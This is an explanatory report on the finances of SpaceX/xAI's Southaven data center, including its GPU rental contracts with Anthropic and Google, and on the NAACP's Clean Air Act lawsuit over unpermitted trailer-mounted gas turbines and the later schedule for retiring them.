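In the first half of 2026, SpaceX's AI segment spent $23.5 billion on capital, meaning long-lasting assets such as buildings, turbines and chips. That is more than the entire $20 billion promised for Southaven, so SpaceX can afford the project. But the figure covers all of its AI sites and doesn't show how much went into MACROHARDRR.

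AI revenue in the same six months was $3.4 billion, so customers paid for only about a seventh of this spending. Starlink's profits couldn't cover the rest, since the segment that includes it earned $4.4 billion in all of 2025. SpaceX as a whole burned through $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. Investors and lenders therefore paid for most of the computers. At the second quarter's pace, AI spending alone would take about 14 months to use up everything SpaceX raised in June.

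The company planned to spend some of the money on power, buying $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion of mobile ones, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. It is unclear how many were meant for Southaven. Mississippi's exemption let each mobile turbine stay for less than twelve months, so a three-year budget suggests that xAI saw them as more than a stopgap. xAI can move a turbine to another site when it reaches that limit, which makes buying one more attractive than it would be for a single project. SpaceX also warned investors that an injunction or a revoked permit could hurt the AI business.

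### The Anthropic contract

SpaceX's biggest computing customer is Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and competes with xAI. The two companies signed cloud services agreements in May 2026. Anthropic uses the chips over the internet, while SpaceX owns and runs them. The prospectus gives the main terms:

- Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the computers online for it.
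- It gets about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with the processors, storage and networking they need.
- After the first three months, either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

Anthropic would pay almost $45 billion over the full term, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. But after the first three months, SpaceX can count on only 90 days of payments at any time, or about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of that total.

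Accounts differ on which data centers the contract covers. Bavto (2026) describes it as exclusive access to Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs. In the prospectus, SpaceX counts 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Both can be right, because Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, said Anthropic was expanding from the first site to the second. The other 105,000 or so GPUs are probably at Colossus 2.

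### The Google contract

Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, according to Bavto. The payments would total about $30 billion over 33 months.

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the $3,800 Anthropic pays, probably because Google is getting newer chips. About two-thirds of Anthropic's GPUs are at Colossus 1, which xAI began filling with chips in 2024.

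It is unclear which buildings hold Google's chips and how easily Google can leave. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) put its new cloud agreements at $14.1 billion of "contracted sales", although the Anthropic and Google contracts alone are worth $75 billion on paper. The smaller figure probably leaves out the months that customers can still cancel. If so, Google is committed for far less than the full 33 months, because even if all $14.1 billion came from Google, it would cover only about 15 months of payments.

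### Whether MACROHARDRR serves outside customers

SpaceX hasn't said that its contract with Anthropic covers MACROHARDRR. The prospectus describes the contract without naming individual buildings. It refers only to "COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", and the second name is ambiguous. An earlier draft called SpaceX's second site MACROHARD, which is the building on Tulane Road in Memphis. The next version, *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), changed this to Colossus II, the name Musk uses for the whole group of buildings. The contract summary could therefore include MACROHARDRR.

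The dates make that unlikely for Anthropic, at least at first. Its computers came online in May and June, but MACROHARDRR was still listed as under construction in September. The Tulane Road building already held a cluster of about 110,000 GPUs, close to the number Anthropic seems to have at Colossus 2. Google is harder to rule out because its contract began in October.

The answer could also change from month to month. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 in June, and it told investors that it could take back rented capacity if it needed it. Even if MACROHARDRR runs only Grok, renting out chips elsewhere leaves xAI with less computing for itself and more reason to fill the new building.

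Southaven is involved in this business either way, because its turbines power the Tulane Road building. If Anthropic's chips are in that building, residents near the power plant have been hearing turbines that power Claude as well as Grok. The rentals probably don't affect xAI's tax breaks, because Mississippi defines data centers broadly.

### What $20 billion buys

The lowest published construction cost for Colossus 2 comes from a confidential March 2026 draft of the prospectus, in which SpaceX wrote that the first two clusters had cost $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By the May draft, SpaceX had removed both numbers and wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower" than the benchmarks.

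The $2.7 million per megawatt almost certainly leaves out the chips. At that price, the first cluster at Colossus 2, with about 210 megawatts of compute power, would have cost $567 million, or about $5,200 for each of its 110,000 GPUs. Google pays more than that to rent one GPU for a month. SpaceX described the figure as "data center construction costs", which might also leave out the price of the existing warehouse, the turbines a mile away and the batteries.

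SpaceX's accounts give a better idea of the full cost. Its AI segment's capital spending from January 2025 to March 2026 was $20.4 billion, close to the amount promised for Southaven. At the start of that period, Colossus 1 already had about 200,000 chips, which needed roughly 0.3 gigawatts. SpaceX put the capacity of its two sites at 0.7 gigawatts in the March draft and about 1.0 gigawatt in the May draft. The $20.4 billion therefore bought between 0.4 and 0.7 gigawatts, or $29 million to $51 million per megawatt.

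| Cost per megawatt | What it covers | What $20 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| $2.7 million | Construction of the first two Colossus 2 clusters | 7.4 gigawatts |
| $12.3 million | Construction at the industry benchmark | 1.6 gigawatts |
| $29 million to $51 million | All AI capital spending, January 2025 to March 2026 | 0.4 to 0.7 gigawatts |

The last row is a rough estimate. Some of the spending may have been for equipment that arrived later, which would make the estimate too high. Any chips that xAI leased would make it too low. But this is the only row that includes chips, so it is the most useful one for judging the governor's announcement.

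At that cost, $20 billion would pay for about 200,000 to 370,000 chips of the kind in the first Colossus 2 cluster. That would make a very large data center, but not one large enough to reach the "nearly 2 gigawatts" in the governor's press release. Going from 0.7 gigawatts to that level would cost xAI about $38 billion to $66 billion. The two promises are compatible only if "more than $20 billion" meant a lot more, or if the sum left out many of the chips.

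### Whether the investment pays back in a month

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports a calculation by PitchBook, a financial data firm that found the $2.7 million figure in the draft. PitchBook combined that figure with Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month and concluded that SpaceX would recover its AI infrastructure spending "in under a month". Even at double the cost, it said, payback would take 2.2 months.

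Those two results don't quite agree, because half of 2.2 months is 1.1 months. They do show roughly how much capacity PitchBook had in mind:

1.1 months × $1.25 billion = $1.375 billion

$1.375 billion ÷ $2.7 million per megawatt = about 510 megawatts

A much bigger problem is that the $2.7 million leaves out the chips that Anthropic is paying to use. At $29 million to $51 million per megawatt, 510 megawatts would cost about $15 billion to $26 billion, which Anthropic's payments would take 12 to 21 months to cover. PitchBook's result is therefore closer to the time needed to pay for the building work.

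SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, made a more modest claim in August, telling investors that the company was getting "less than a one-year payback". The Anthropic contract doesn't quite support that, but the Google contract might. If Google's 110,000 GPUs use as much power as the first Colossus 2 cluster, they would have cost about $6 billion to $11 billion, which Google would pay in 7 to 12 months.

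All of these payback periods are based on revenue and leave out what SpaceX spends on gas, staff, repairs and interest, so the true payback takes longer. Anthropic could also leave well before then, and the 90 days of payments that SpaceX can count on would cover only 14 to 25 percent of the estimated cost.

### The case for leasing

The rental business looked much better in the third quarter than it had in the spring. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue nearly tripled in three months to $7.56 billion and that SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company. The operating profit was $2.79 billion, of which $2.37 billion came from the segment that includes Starlink. The rocket and AI businesses together therefore earned about $0.4 billion, after losing $3.1 billion in the first quarter.

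Rentals account for much of the change. They brought in $1.6 billion of new revenue in the second quarter, almost all of the increase over the first, Bavto reported. The growth in the third quarter also included revenue from Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX bought for $60 billion. Google's payments and another $6.7 billion of six-month contracts began only in October, after the quarter ended. Musk predicted that SpaceX's revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by December, according to Fortune (2026). The third quarter's annual rate of about $58 billion was far short of that, even with the new contracts added.

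SemiAnalysis is among the most enthusiastic observers. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) write that the Anthropic and Google deals made SpaceX "the most profitable neocloud on earth" (a neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips). They report that SpaceX plans to add about 13 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, of which they say they have identified more than 9.

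Speed is a large part of SpaceX's advantage. Anthropic and Google compete with Grok and would presumably rather not pay its owner billions of dollars a year. Their willingness to do so suggests they couldn't get enough computing elsewhere in time. SpaceX can charge a lot for chips that are running now, which is also the best commercial argument for building xAI's Southaven power supply so hurriedly.

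The 90-day notice period can help SpaceX too. SpaceX can end Anthropic's contract if rents rise and it can charge another customer more, or if xAI needs the chips for Grok.

### The risks

The business depends on very few customers. Anthropic, paying the full fee, spent $3.75 billion in the third quarter, about half of SpaceX's AI revenue. ICT Business names only two other customers, Google and Reflection AI. Cursor had also agreed to use SpaceX's computers, but it is now part of SpaceX and no longer brings in outside money.

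These customers are also building or renting computing capacity elsewhere. The shortage that lets SpaceX charge high prices in 2026 may be over by 2028, partly because SpaceX itself plans to add so much capacity. Despite the contracts' long terms, a customer with a 90-day exit can then leave, or threaten to leave and ask for a lower price.

Older chips will be worth less by then in any case. The gap between what Anthropic and Google pay per GPU gives some idea of how much less, although the contracts may differ in other ways. If the GPUs that Google rents today are worth only as much in 2029 as Anthropic's older mix is now, SpaceX would get less than half the current price for them. The operating profit already allows for some loss of value, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life. If the chips don't last as long as expected, the profit is overstated.

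SpaceX is also borrowing heavily. Gerut reported that analysts expected its debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, and its capital spending from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197.4 billion in 2028. SpaceX has to pay interest even if a large customer leaves. It could probably survive losing Anthropic, since it has Starlink and could use the chips for Grok, but it would have less money and less reason to buy new ones.

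Such a slowdown would hurt Southaven's budget, because the city can't keep collecting the $20 million a year that the mayor forecast unless xAI keeps buying computers. Those purchases depend partly on whether companies like Anthropic and Google still want to rent computing from SpaceX in 2028.

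## The Clean Air Act lawsuit, April to December 2026

On April 14, 2026, the NAACP and its Mississippi State Conference sued xAI and MZX Tech in federal court in northern Mississippi over the first 27 temporary turbines at the Southaven power plant. The NAACP was already seeking an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, when SpaceX warned investors that one could hurt its AI business.

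The turbines in the lawsuit power Colossus 2, and in April xAI hadn't said how it would power MACROHARDRR. But xAI's schedule in Southaven relied on running turbines before it had a permit, which the lawsuit challenges.

### The claims and the penalty

The NAACP makes three claims:

| Claim | What xAI allegedly failed to do | What the NAACP has to show about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| State permits | Get a construction permit, certify the construction and get an operating permit | It is a stationary source |
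| Major source of common pollutants | Get a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit and use the best available controls | It is stationary and could emit at least 250 tons a year of one pollutant |
| Major source of toxic pollutants | Meet the federal formaldehyde limit, test, monitor and report | It is stationary and could emit at least 10 tons a year of one pollutant |

The claim about state permits is the easiest to prove, because the permit requirement applies to a stationary plant of any size. The other claims also depend on how much the plant emits. The NAACP estimates that it could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, so the plant would be a major source even if that estimate were far too high. The NAACP's formaldehyde estimate of 19 tons leaves less room for error.

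The NAACP asked the court to declare that xAI broke the law and to bar the plant from running unless it complies with the Clean Air Act. It also asked for the best available pollution controls, other measures to make up for the harm, and its legal costs. The request covers the plant as well as the 27 turbines, so it probably extends to turbines that xAI added later. xAI was using 69 turbines by October, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026).

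The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. The NAACP dates the start of construction to August 1, 2025, which was 492 days before December 5, 2026, counting both dates. For one continuous violation, the maximum would be:

492 days × $124,426 = $61.2 million

If the court counted each of the three claims as a separate violation on each of those days, the maximum penalty would be about $184 million. At the full fee, Anthropic's payments for SpaceX's computers exceed that amount in less than five days. The court can set a much lower penalty, and almost all of it would go to the U.S. Treasury. An order to turn off the turbines would be far worse for xAI than the penalty.

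### Citizen suits and the 60-day notice

The Clean Air Act lets private parties bring a citizen suit in federal court against a polluter for violating an emission limit or building a plant without a required permit. These suits let people enforce the law when the regulator doesn't, including when it believes no violation has occurred.

For most violations, the plaintiffs must notify the polluter, the state and the EPA at least 60 days before they sue. That gives the company time to comply and the regulators time to bring their own case. If the EPA or the state is already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation in court, a citizen suit over it can't go ahead. The NAACP's lawyers sent their notice on February 13 and sued exactly 60 days later. (They could have brought the claim about the Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit immediately, because the Act requires no notice for it.)

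Neither regulator sued. Mississippi had told xAI that the turbines didn't need permits, so the state had no violation to prosecute. It reached an agreement with MZX Tech in July, after the lawsuit had begun, but through an administrative order rather than a court case.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the pollution affects them. An organization can do this through its members, and the NAACP describes several. One is a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines and worries that their exhaust will give her a lung disease. Another is a retired man who lives about five miles away and spends most of his time working outdoors.

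### Is a turbine on a trailer a mobile source?

Mississippi exempts mobile sources from its permit rules, so most of the case depends on whether that term covers xAI's turbines. The NAACP says it doesn't, and its argument has four steps:

1. A federal emission standard covers stationary gas turbines that can burn fuel at a rate of at least 10 million British thermal units an hour. All 27 turbines exceed that.
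2. Under the standard, even a turbine on a vehicle is stationary unless it is self-propelled or "intended to be propelled while performing its function".
3. Under the Clean Air Act, equipment that has to meet such a standard is a stationary source.
4. A stationary source is not a mobile source, so Mississippi's exemption doesn't apply.

This definition depends on what a machine does while it runs. xAI's turbines generate electricity while their trailers are parked, unlike a truck's engine, which runs to move the truck. In its July 2025 letter, MDEQ instead considered whether the machine could be moved.

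The last step in the NAACP's argument is the weakest because it uses federal definitions to interpret a term in a state rule. The complaint quotes Mississippi's definition of a stationary source but no state definition of a mobile one, which left xAI's lawyers room to challenge that step. In June they asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), which draws on reports by CNBC and TechCrunch.

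xAI had a reasonable case for that reading. In ordinary English, a machine that arrives on a truck and can leave on one is mobile. The state agency that administers the rule reads it the same way, and judges often listen to an agency about its own rules. There are also good reasons to exempt some portable generators. A hospital that loses power in a storm can't wait seven months for a permit.

MDEQ's interpretation of the exemption has no size limit. A company could put a power plant large enough for a city on trailers without a permit, while a neighbor would need one for a single medium-sized turbine on a concrete foundation. The interpretation also doesn't fit the reason for the exemption, because the EPA had no emission standards for manufacturers of trailer-mounted turbines like those for makers of cars and trucks. If the turbines counted as mobile for all purposes, hardly any emission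 rules would apply to them.

xAI also argued that it had relied on MDEQ's letter. This is a better argument about the penalty than about the permit. A regulator's mistake doesn't change what federal law requires, but courts normally consider good faith when they set a fine, and xAI did ask before it installed anything. The argument gets weaker over time, though. From February 13, xAI knew that the NAACP considered the turbines illegal and was preparing to sue, and it went on to install dozens more.

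### The request for a preliminary injunction

A case like this can take years. On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued. In *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, Earthjustice's lawyers complained that xAI had responded to the alleged violations by adding more turbines.

A judge deciding such a request considers whether the plaintiffs are likely to win and whether they would suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the burden on the defendant and takes the public interest into account.

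The NAACP expected xAI to argue that the turbines were temporary and that it already had a permit for a 41-turbine plant on the site. "Intentions aren't grounds for an exemption," the NAACP wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*. It added that the permit was for a plant xAI hadn't built yet. Both of the NAACP's replies are sound, because Mississippi's list of exemptions doesn't include temporary equipment, and a permit for one set of turbines, with its own emission limits, doesn't cover another set.

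The NAACP argued that its members were losing sleep, spending less time in their gardens and seeing less of their families. It also said the pollution could increase the risk of heart disease and asthma attacks. xAI disputes that the turbines have harmed anyone's health or caused violations of federal air quality standards.

The court scheduled a hearing on the request for August 24. Before then, the federal government asked it to end the entire case.

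### The government's claim that it can end the case

On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff, formally on the NAACP's side, and then have it dismissed. It wanted a dismissal "with prejudice", which would prevent the NAACP from suing again over the same claims. U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

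1. The Clean Air Act lets the government intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time".
2. A party that intervenes by right has the same status as an original party.
3. Federal court rules let a plaintiff drop a case without the judge's approval until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither.
4. The government is the main enforcer of the Act, so it can drop the whole case even if the NAACP objects.

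The last step of the argument is weak because a plaintiff can normally drop its own claims, but not those of another plaintiff who wants to continue.

The department's best support for that step is a 1987 Supreme Court decision on a similar law, the Clean Water Act. The justices imagined a case in which the EPA ordered a polluter to comply and agreed not to seek a fine. If a private group could then sue for the fine, they wrote, the EPA would lose much of its freedom to decide how to enforce the law. But the EPA had made the polluter comply in that example, while neither the EPA nor Mississippi had required xAI to get a permit for the turbines. The department replied that deciding not to enforce the law is also a use of its authority.

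The text of the Clean Air Act is a bigger problem for the government. The government can block a citizen suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently, but the act doesn't give it a power to dismiss the suit. Congress clearly knew how to write such a rule, because the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, explicitly lets the government dismiss suits that private parties bring. The department mentions that power in its memo.

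The department also argued that Article II of the Constitution, which gives executive power to the president, lets the president decide which violations to pursue. It said that because the penalties go to the Treasury, the NAACP was doing the government's job over the government's objection. It quoted the late Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote in a dissent that citizen suits could turn a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA".

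As the department acknowledged, the Supreme Court majority in that case held in 2000 that a fine paid to the Treasury can help a plaintiff by discouraging further pollution. An injunction turning off the turbines would help a neighbor even more directly, whether or not the government also has an interest in the case. The department said the injunction request made no difference because its right to dismiss covered the whole suit.

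The constitutional question was less settled than the question about the Act's text. In a 2024 case, eight judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, expressed concern that citizen suits could take over the executive branch's role. Seven others saw no such problem in that case, partly because the federal government supported the suit. The government opposed the suit against xAI.

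Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk's Company, xAI* quotes the group's director of enforcement, Laura Thoms, as saying there was "no moral or legal precedent" for the request. A more neutral article from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, notes that nearly every major federal environmental law allows citizen suits, so the outcome would matter well beyond xAI. If the government won, it could protect any company it favored from suits under those laws just by joining the case.

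The government also had to fix an apparent mistake in its June motion to intervene, which came from the United States, although the Act gives the right to intervene to the EPA's administrator. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that in July the Justice Department said the administrator, Lee Zeldin, also supported the motion. The NAACP had asked the judge to strike the government's request to intervene. The government responded that the NAACP was trying to carry out "its own environmental-enforcement goals", according to MLex's *US defends right to intervene in NAACP's xAI air pollution lawsuit* (2026).

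### Grok and national security

The Justice Department filed a declaration with its motion from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer. Stanley called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier (most advanced) models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical operations on secret and top-secret networks.

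His most striking example was Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran. Stanley wrote that Grok, used through a Pentagon system called Maven, had enabled U.S. forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. His account is good evidence that the military used Grok in combat but weaker evidence that it needed Grok, since he doesn't compare Grok with another model or with people doing the same work.

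It is also unclear how much of that depends on the Southaven turbines. Stanley wrote that xAI uses Colossus 2 "to train and upgrade its Grok models", according to the trade publication ESG Dive, so losing the turbines would delay new versions of Grok. But running the version the military already has takes far fewer chips than training, and xAI could presumably do that somewhere else. Moving a classified system takes time and security approvals, so a sudden shutdown could still be disruptive.

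xAI later went further than Stanley. In October, its lawyers told the Fifth Circuit that under the injunction the NAACP wanted, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). That is hard to believe of a company whose owner rents hundreds of thousands of GPUs to others and has told investors it can take capacity back. In the same brief, xAI's lawyers wrote that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. So part of the electricity at stake serves SpaceX's paying customers, and xAI could give priority to Grok if it had to.

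Mississippi supported the government too. The state said that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption" to its economy, and that the lawsuit interfered with the Clean Air Act's division of work between state and federal regulators.

The Justice Department argued that the judge shouldn't evaluate any of these reasons when she decided whether to dismiss the case, because the government had an absolute right to drop the suit. The military's needs matter more to the preliminary injunction, because there a judge has to consider the public interest. A judge who took those needs seriously could order less than a complete shutdown, such as giving xAI time to move work elsewhere or having it turn off the dirtiest turbines first.

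### The appeal to the Fifth Circuit

By September, U.S. District Judge Debra Brown hadn't ruled in writing on the government's motion. According to xAI's brief, she had said she intended to deny intervention and move ahead in October. The August date for the injunction hearing had passed, and xAI described a hearing as "looming".

The government appealed on September 18. It argued that such a long delay amounted to a "constructive denial", meaning the judge had in effect refused its request without saying so. It also asked the Fifth Circuit for a stay, which would pause the case in Judge Brown's court.

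xAI supported the stay in its October 12 brief. Its lawyers wrote that a shutdown would cost the company billions of dollars and affect hundreds of millions of users. They called the turbines "truly temporary", pointing out that a state order sets a retirement date for each one and that xAI had already removed nearly a dozen. xAI was still using 69 that month by Lin's count, so the plant as a whole had lasted well beyond the year that MDEQ originally allowed each machine.

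The Fifth Circuit denied the stay, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The denial let Judge Brown continue, but it didn't settle whether the government could end a citizen suit, because an appeals court can refuse to pause a case without deciding who is right.

### October 19: the government can join but can't end the case

On October 19, Judge Brown granted the government's request to let the EPA's administrator intervene, which the Act clearly supports, but refused its request to dismiss the case. She also held that the government's September appeal had been premature.

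She accepted that the EPA is a primary enforcer of the Clean Air Act but wrote, as quoted by Lin, that this doesn't give the government "complete control over all Clean Air Act litigation". She added that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the law "for whatever reason". This is the better reading of the Act, because people most need citizen suits when the government has decided not to act, and the suits would be of little use if the government could then stop them.

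The order didn't decide whether xAI had broken the law. It also left the EPA free to participate if the agency filed a formal statement of its claims by October 23. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) called citizen suits "an essential backstop" for communities when regulators fail to hold polluters accountable.

The government filed its complaint by the deadline. It asked Judge Brown to declare that the government had the right to dismiss the suit and that the NAACP couldn't continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). She had rejected that position four days earlier, so the government was probably repeating it to preserve the issue for another appeal.

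In June, the Justice Department wrote that the AI work powered by the turbines "supports" military operations. In October, it made the stronger claim that the work "is essential to" them, still based on Stanley's declaration from June.

### October 30: the turbines aren't mobile sources

Eleven days after the first order, Judge Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, rejecting all of its main arguments. This ruling covered the turbine dispute in much more depth than the first.

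The judge held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan. The plan adopts federal rules, under which the plant isn't a mobile source, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Mississippi's own adoption of those rules addresses the weakest step in the NAACP's argument. The judge found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but that the view didn't bind the court.

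She also ruled that the NAACP has statutory standing (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*), meaning that the Clean Air Act allows this kind of plaintiff to bring this kind of claim. The Act's text supports her ruling, because it lets citizens enforce "any requirement to obtain a permit as a condition of operations".

xAI's remaining arguments were constitutional. It claimed that citizen suits take over the president's power under Article II and that Congress can't give government power to private parties. Judge Brown answered that people who bring citizen suits act for themselves and seek penalties that help repair their own harm, so they are "not exercising the federal government's executive power", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. This follows the Supreme Court's 2000 decision. It also undermines the government's position, which relied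 on the same idea about executive power.

When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the NAACP still had to prove how much the turbines could emit and which controls xAI used. Judge Brown also had yet to decide on a penalty or an injunction.

Nobody seriously disputes that the turbines sat on trailers and ran without permits, so the main question was how the law classifies them. After the ruling, xAI has lost its best defense to the state permit claim, unless the judge changes her mind or an appeals court overrules her. It has more room to contest the formaldehyde claim, because estimated emissions are closer to the legal threshold.

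The ruling also helps the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction. Its lawyers can now cite the judge's opinion to show they are likely to win, so the remaining argument is mostly about whether the harm to neighbors outweighs the harm from turning off the power.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

As far as public reports show, the case was still open in early December, and Judge Brown had not ruled on the preliminary injunction. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, the plaintiffs' page on the lawsuit, lists the October 30 decision as the latest development.

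xAI normally couldn't appeal that decision until the case ended, unless the courts gave it special permission. But an injunction would let it appeal right away. The Fifth Circuit would then probably have to consider whether a trailer-mounted turbine is a mobile source, and its judges' division in 2024 suggests that the constitutional arguments would get a more sympathetic hearing there than they did from Judge Brown.

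An injunction would also have little left to stop if xAI replaces the temporary turbines with permitted ones by July 2027, as its agreement with the state requires. The Justice Department cites a Fifth Circuit decision that ended a citizen suit after the EPA had brought a polluter into compliance, and xAI could try a similar argument. The NAACP would answer that the turbines had already run for many months without permits, and that a company shouldn't escape the penalty by finishing its permanent plant before the court rules.

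## From temporary turbines to batteries and the grid, April to December 2026

In the three months after the NAACP sued, xAI almost doubled the number of temporary turbines in Southaven. In August it began replacing them with permanent turbines, large batteries and power from the public grid.

### From 27 turbines to 69

The NAACP (2026) counted 27 turbines in the complaint it filed on April 14, the same number xAI had given in January. But 37 were on the site by that day, according to the inventory that the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality attached to its July agreement with MZX Tech. Seven had arrived between March 24 and 27, and three more on April 3.

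Later counts were also lower than the actual number of turbines. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* gives 46 for May. On July 14, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) repeated a count of 59 that Reuters had taken from emails between regulators and xAI's consultants. The July 30 agreement put the total at 69.

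| Date | Reported count | Who counted | Turbines on site, by the state's inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 14 | 27 | NAACP | 37 |
| May | 46 | Mississippi Today | 45 on May 1, 58 by May 9 |
| July 14 | 59 | Reuters, from regulators' emails | 67 |
| July 30 | 69 | The state and MZX Tech | 69 |

The figure of 59 probably describes early June, since the inventory reaches that number on June 9. xAI sent the state an updated list on June 12, so it had told the regulator, but not the public, about far more than 27 turbines. In June the plaintiffs told the court that xAI had added 24 turbines, according to Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceX adds more turbines as court fight continues*. The inventory shows 23 arrivals between the complaint and that filing, so their count was close if it started from April 14.

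One reason for the confusion is that xAI didn't have to announce new turbines. In May, MDEQ told Mississippi Today that the company could add "temporary-mobile" units without notifying the agency. Asked whether there was any limit on their number, MDEQ said it was "evaluating the situation".

The 42 turbines that xAI added between March 24 and July 15 have an expected output of 1,197 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity of the permanent plant. The first arrived thirteen days after the state issued the permit for that plant. Half of the 42 are Mitsubishi FT8s, a 30-megawatt design derived from an airliner engine, and the rest are more TM2500s.

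All 42 use water injection rather than selective catalytic reduction, the stronger control for NOx. The fourteen small turbines that have selective catalytic reduction therefore went from 36 percent of the site's expected output when there were 27 turbines to 11 percent when there were 69.

### What 1,775 megawatts means

By July the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, the sum of the nameplate ratings in the inventory. Gaffney compares this to the state's largest power plants. The inventory's expected outputs add up to 1,702 megawatts, and most of the difference comes from the fourteen small turbines.

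Even the lower figure is probably too high for a Mississippi summer. A gas turbine typically loses at least a tenth of its output when the air warms from 59 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature the inventory assumes, to 95 degrees. That would reduce the plant's output to about 1,530 megawatts unless xAI cools the intake air.

Both numbers are the turbines' combined output at full power, with none in reserve or shut down for maintenance. The plant also can't deliver more electricity than the data center uses. In May, SpaceX put the computing capacity of its two Memphis sites at about 1.0 gigawatt, and Colossus 1 accounts for roughly 0.3 gigawatts of that. Even with cooling, Colossus 2 would have needed only around 0.8 to 1.1 gigawatts from the turbines. xAI was probably installing turbines before the chips that would use their power.

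Gaffney also writes that 1,775 megawatts could supply more than 1.4 million homes. That is about 1.3 kilowatts per home, close to an American household's average draw, so the comparison assumes that every turbine runs at its full rating all year. The comparison fairly conveys the plant's size but overstates how much electricity the plant makes.

### The agreement to retire all 69

Under the exemption of July 2025, each temporary turbine could stay for no more than twelve months. The first three arrived on August 1, 2025, so their limit would have expired on July 31, 2026. On July 30, MDEQ's executive director, Chris Wells, signed an agreed order with MZX Tech. The order sets a date by which each of the 69 turbines must stop running.

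| Last day of operation | Turbines | Expected output | NOx control | Output left afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 to 28, 2026 | 11 | 273 megawatts | Water injection | 1,429 megawatts |
| December 17, 2026 | 2 | 50 megawatts | Water injection | 1,379 megawatts |
| December 31, 2026 | 14 | 182 megawatts | Selective catalytic reduction | 1,197 megawatts |
| March and April 2027 | 18 | 505 megawatts | Water injection | 692 megawatts |
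| May to July 14, 2027 | 24 | 692 megawatts | Water injection | 0 |

These dates change nothing for 55 of the turbines, which must stop exactly when their twelve months are up, as MDEQ had already required. The small turbine that arrived in January 2026 must stop five days early. The remaining 13 can run longer than a year, the first three by five months and the later ones by about a month. According to the order, supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. MDEQ declined to tell Mississippi Today anything more about why it granted the extension.

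Choosing these thirteen is defensible because they have the best pollution controls on the site and, according to the manufacturer's specifications, can meet the permanent plant's permit limits. Oddly, though, all the turbines with selective catalytic reduction will be off after December 31, while 42 without it can keep running for months. If the aim were to reduce pollution as quickly as possible, the state would have asked xAI to retire those 42 first.

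The order adds several conditions to the original exemption:

1. xAI can't bring any more temporary turbines to the site after July 15, 2026.
2. It has to keep each turbine's pollution controls working until that turbine stops for good.
3. Every two weeks it has to tell MDEQ which turbines it has shut down.
4. Within 60 days it has to begin emissions tests on the fourteen small turbines, and afterward monitor their temperature and pressure continuously.

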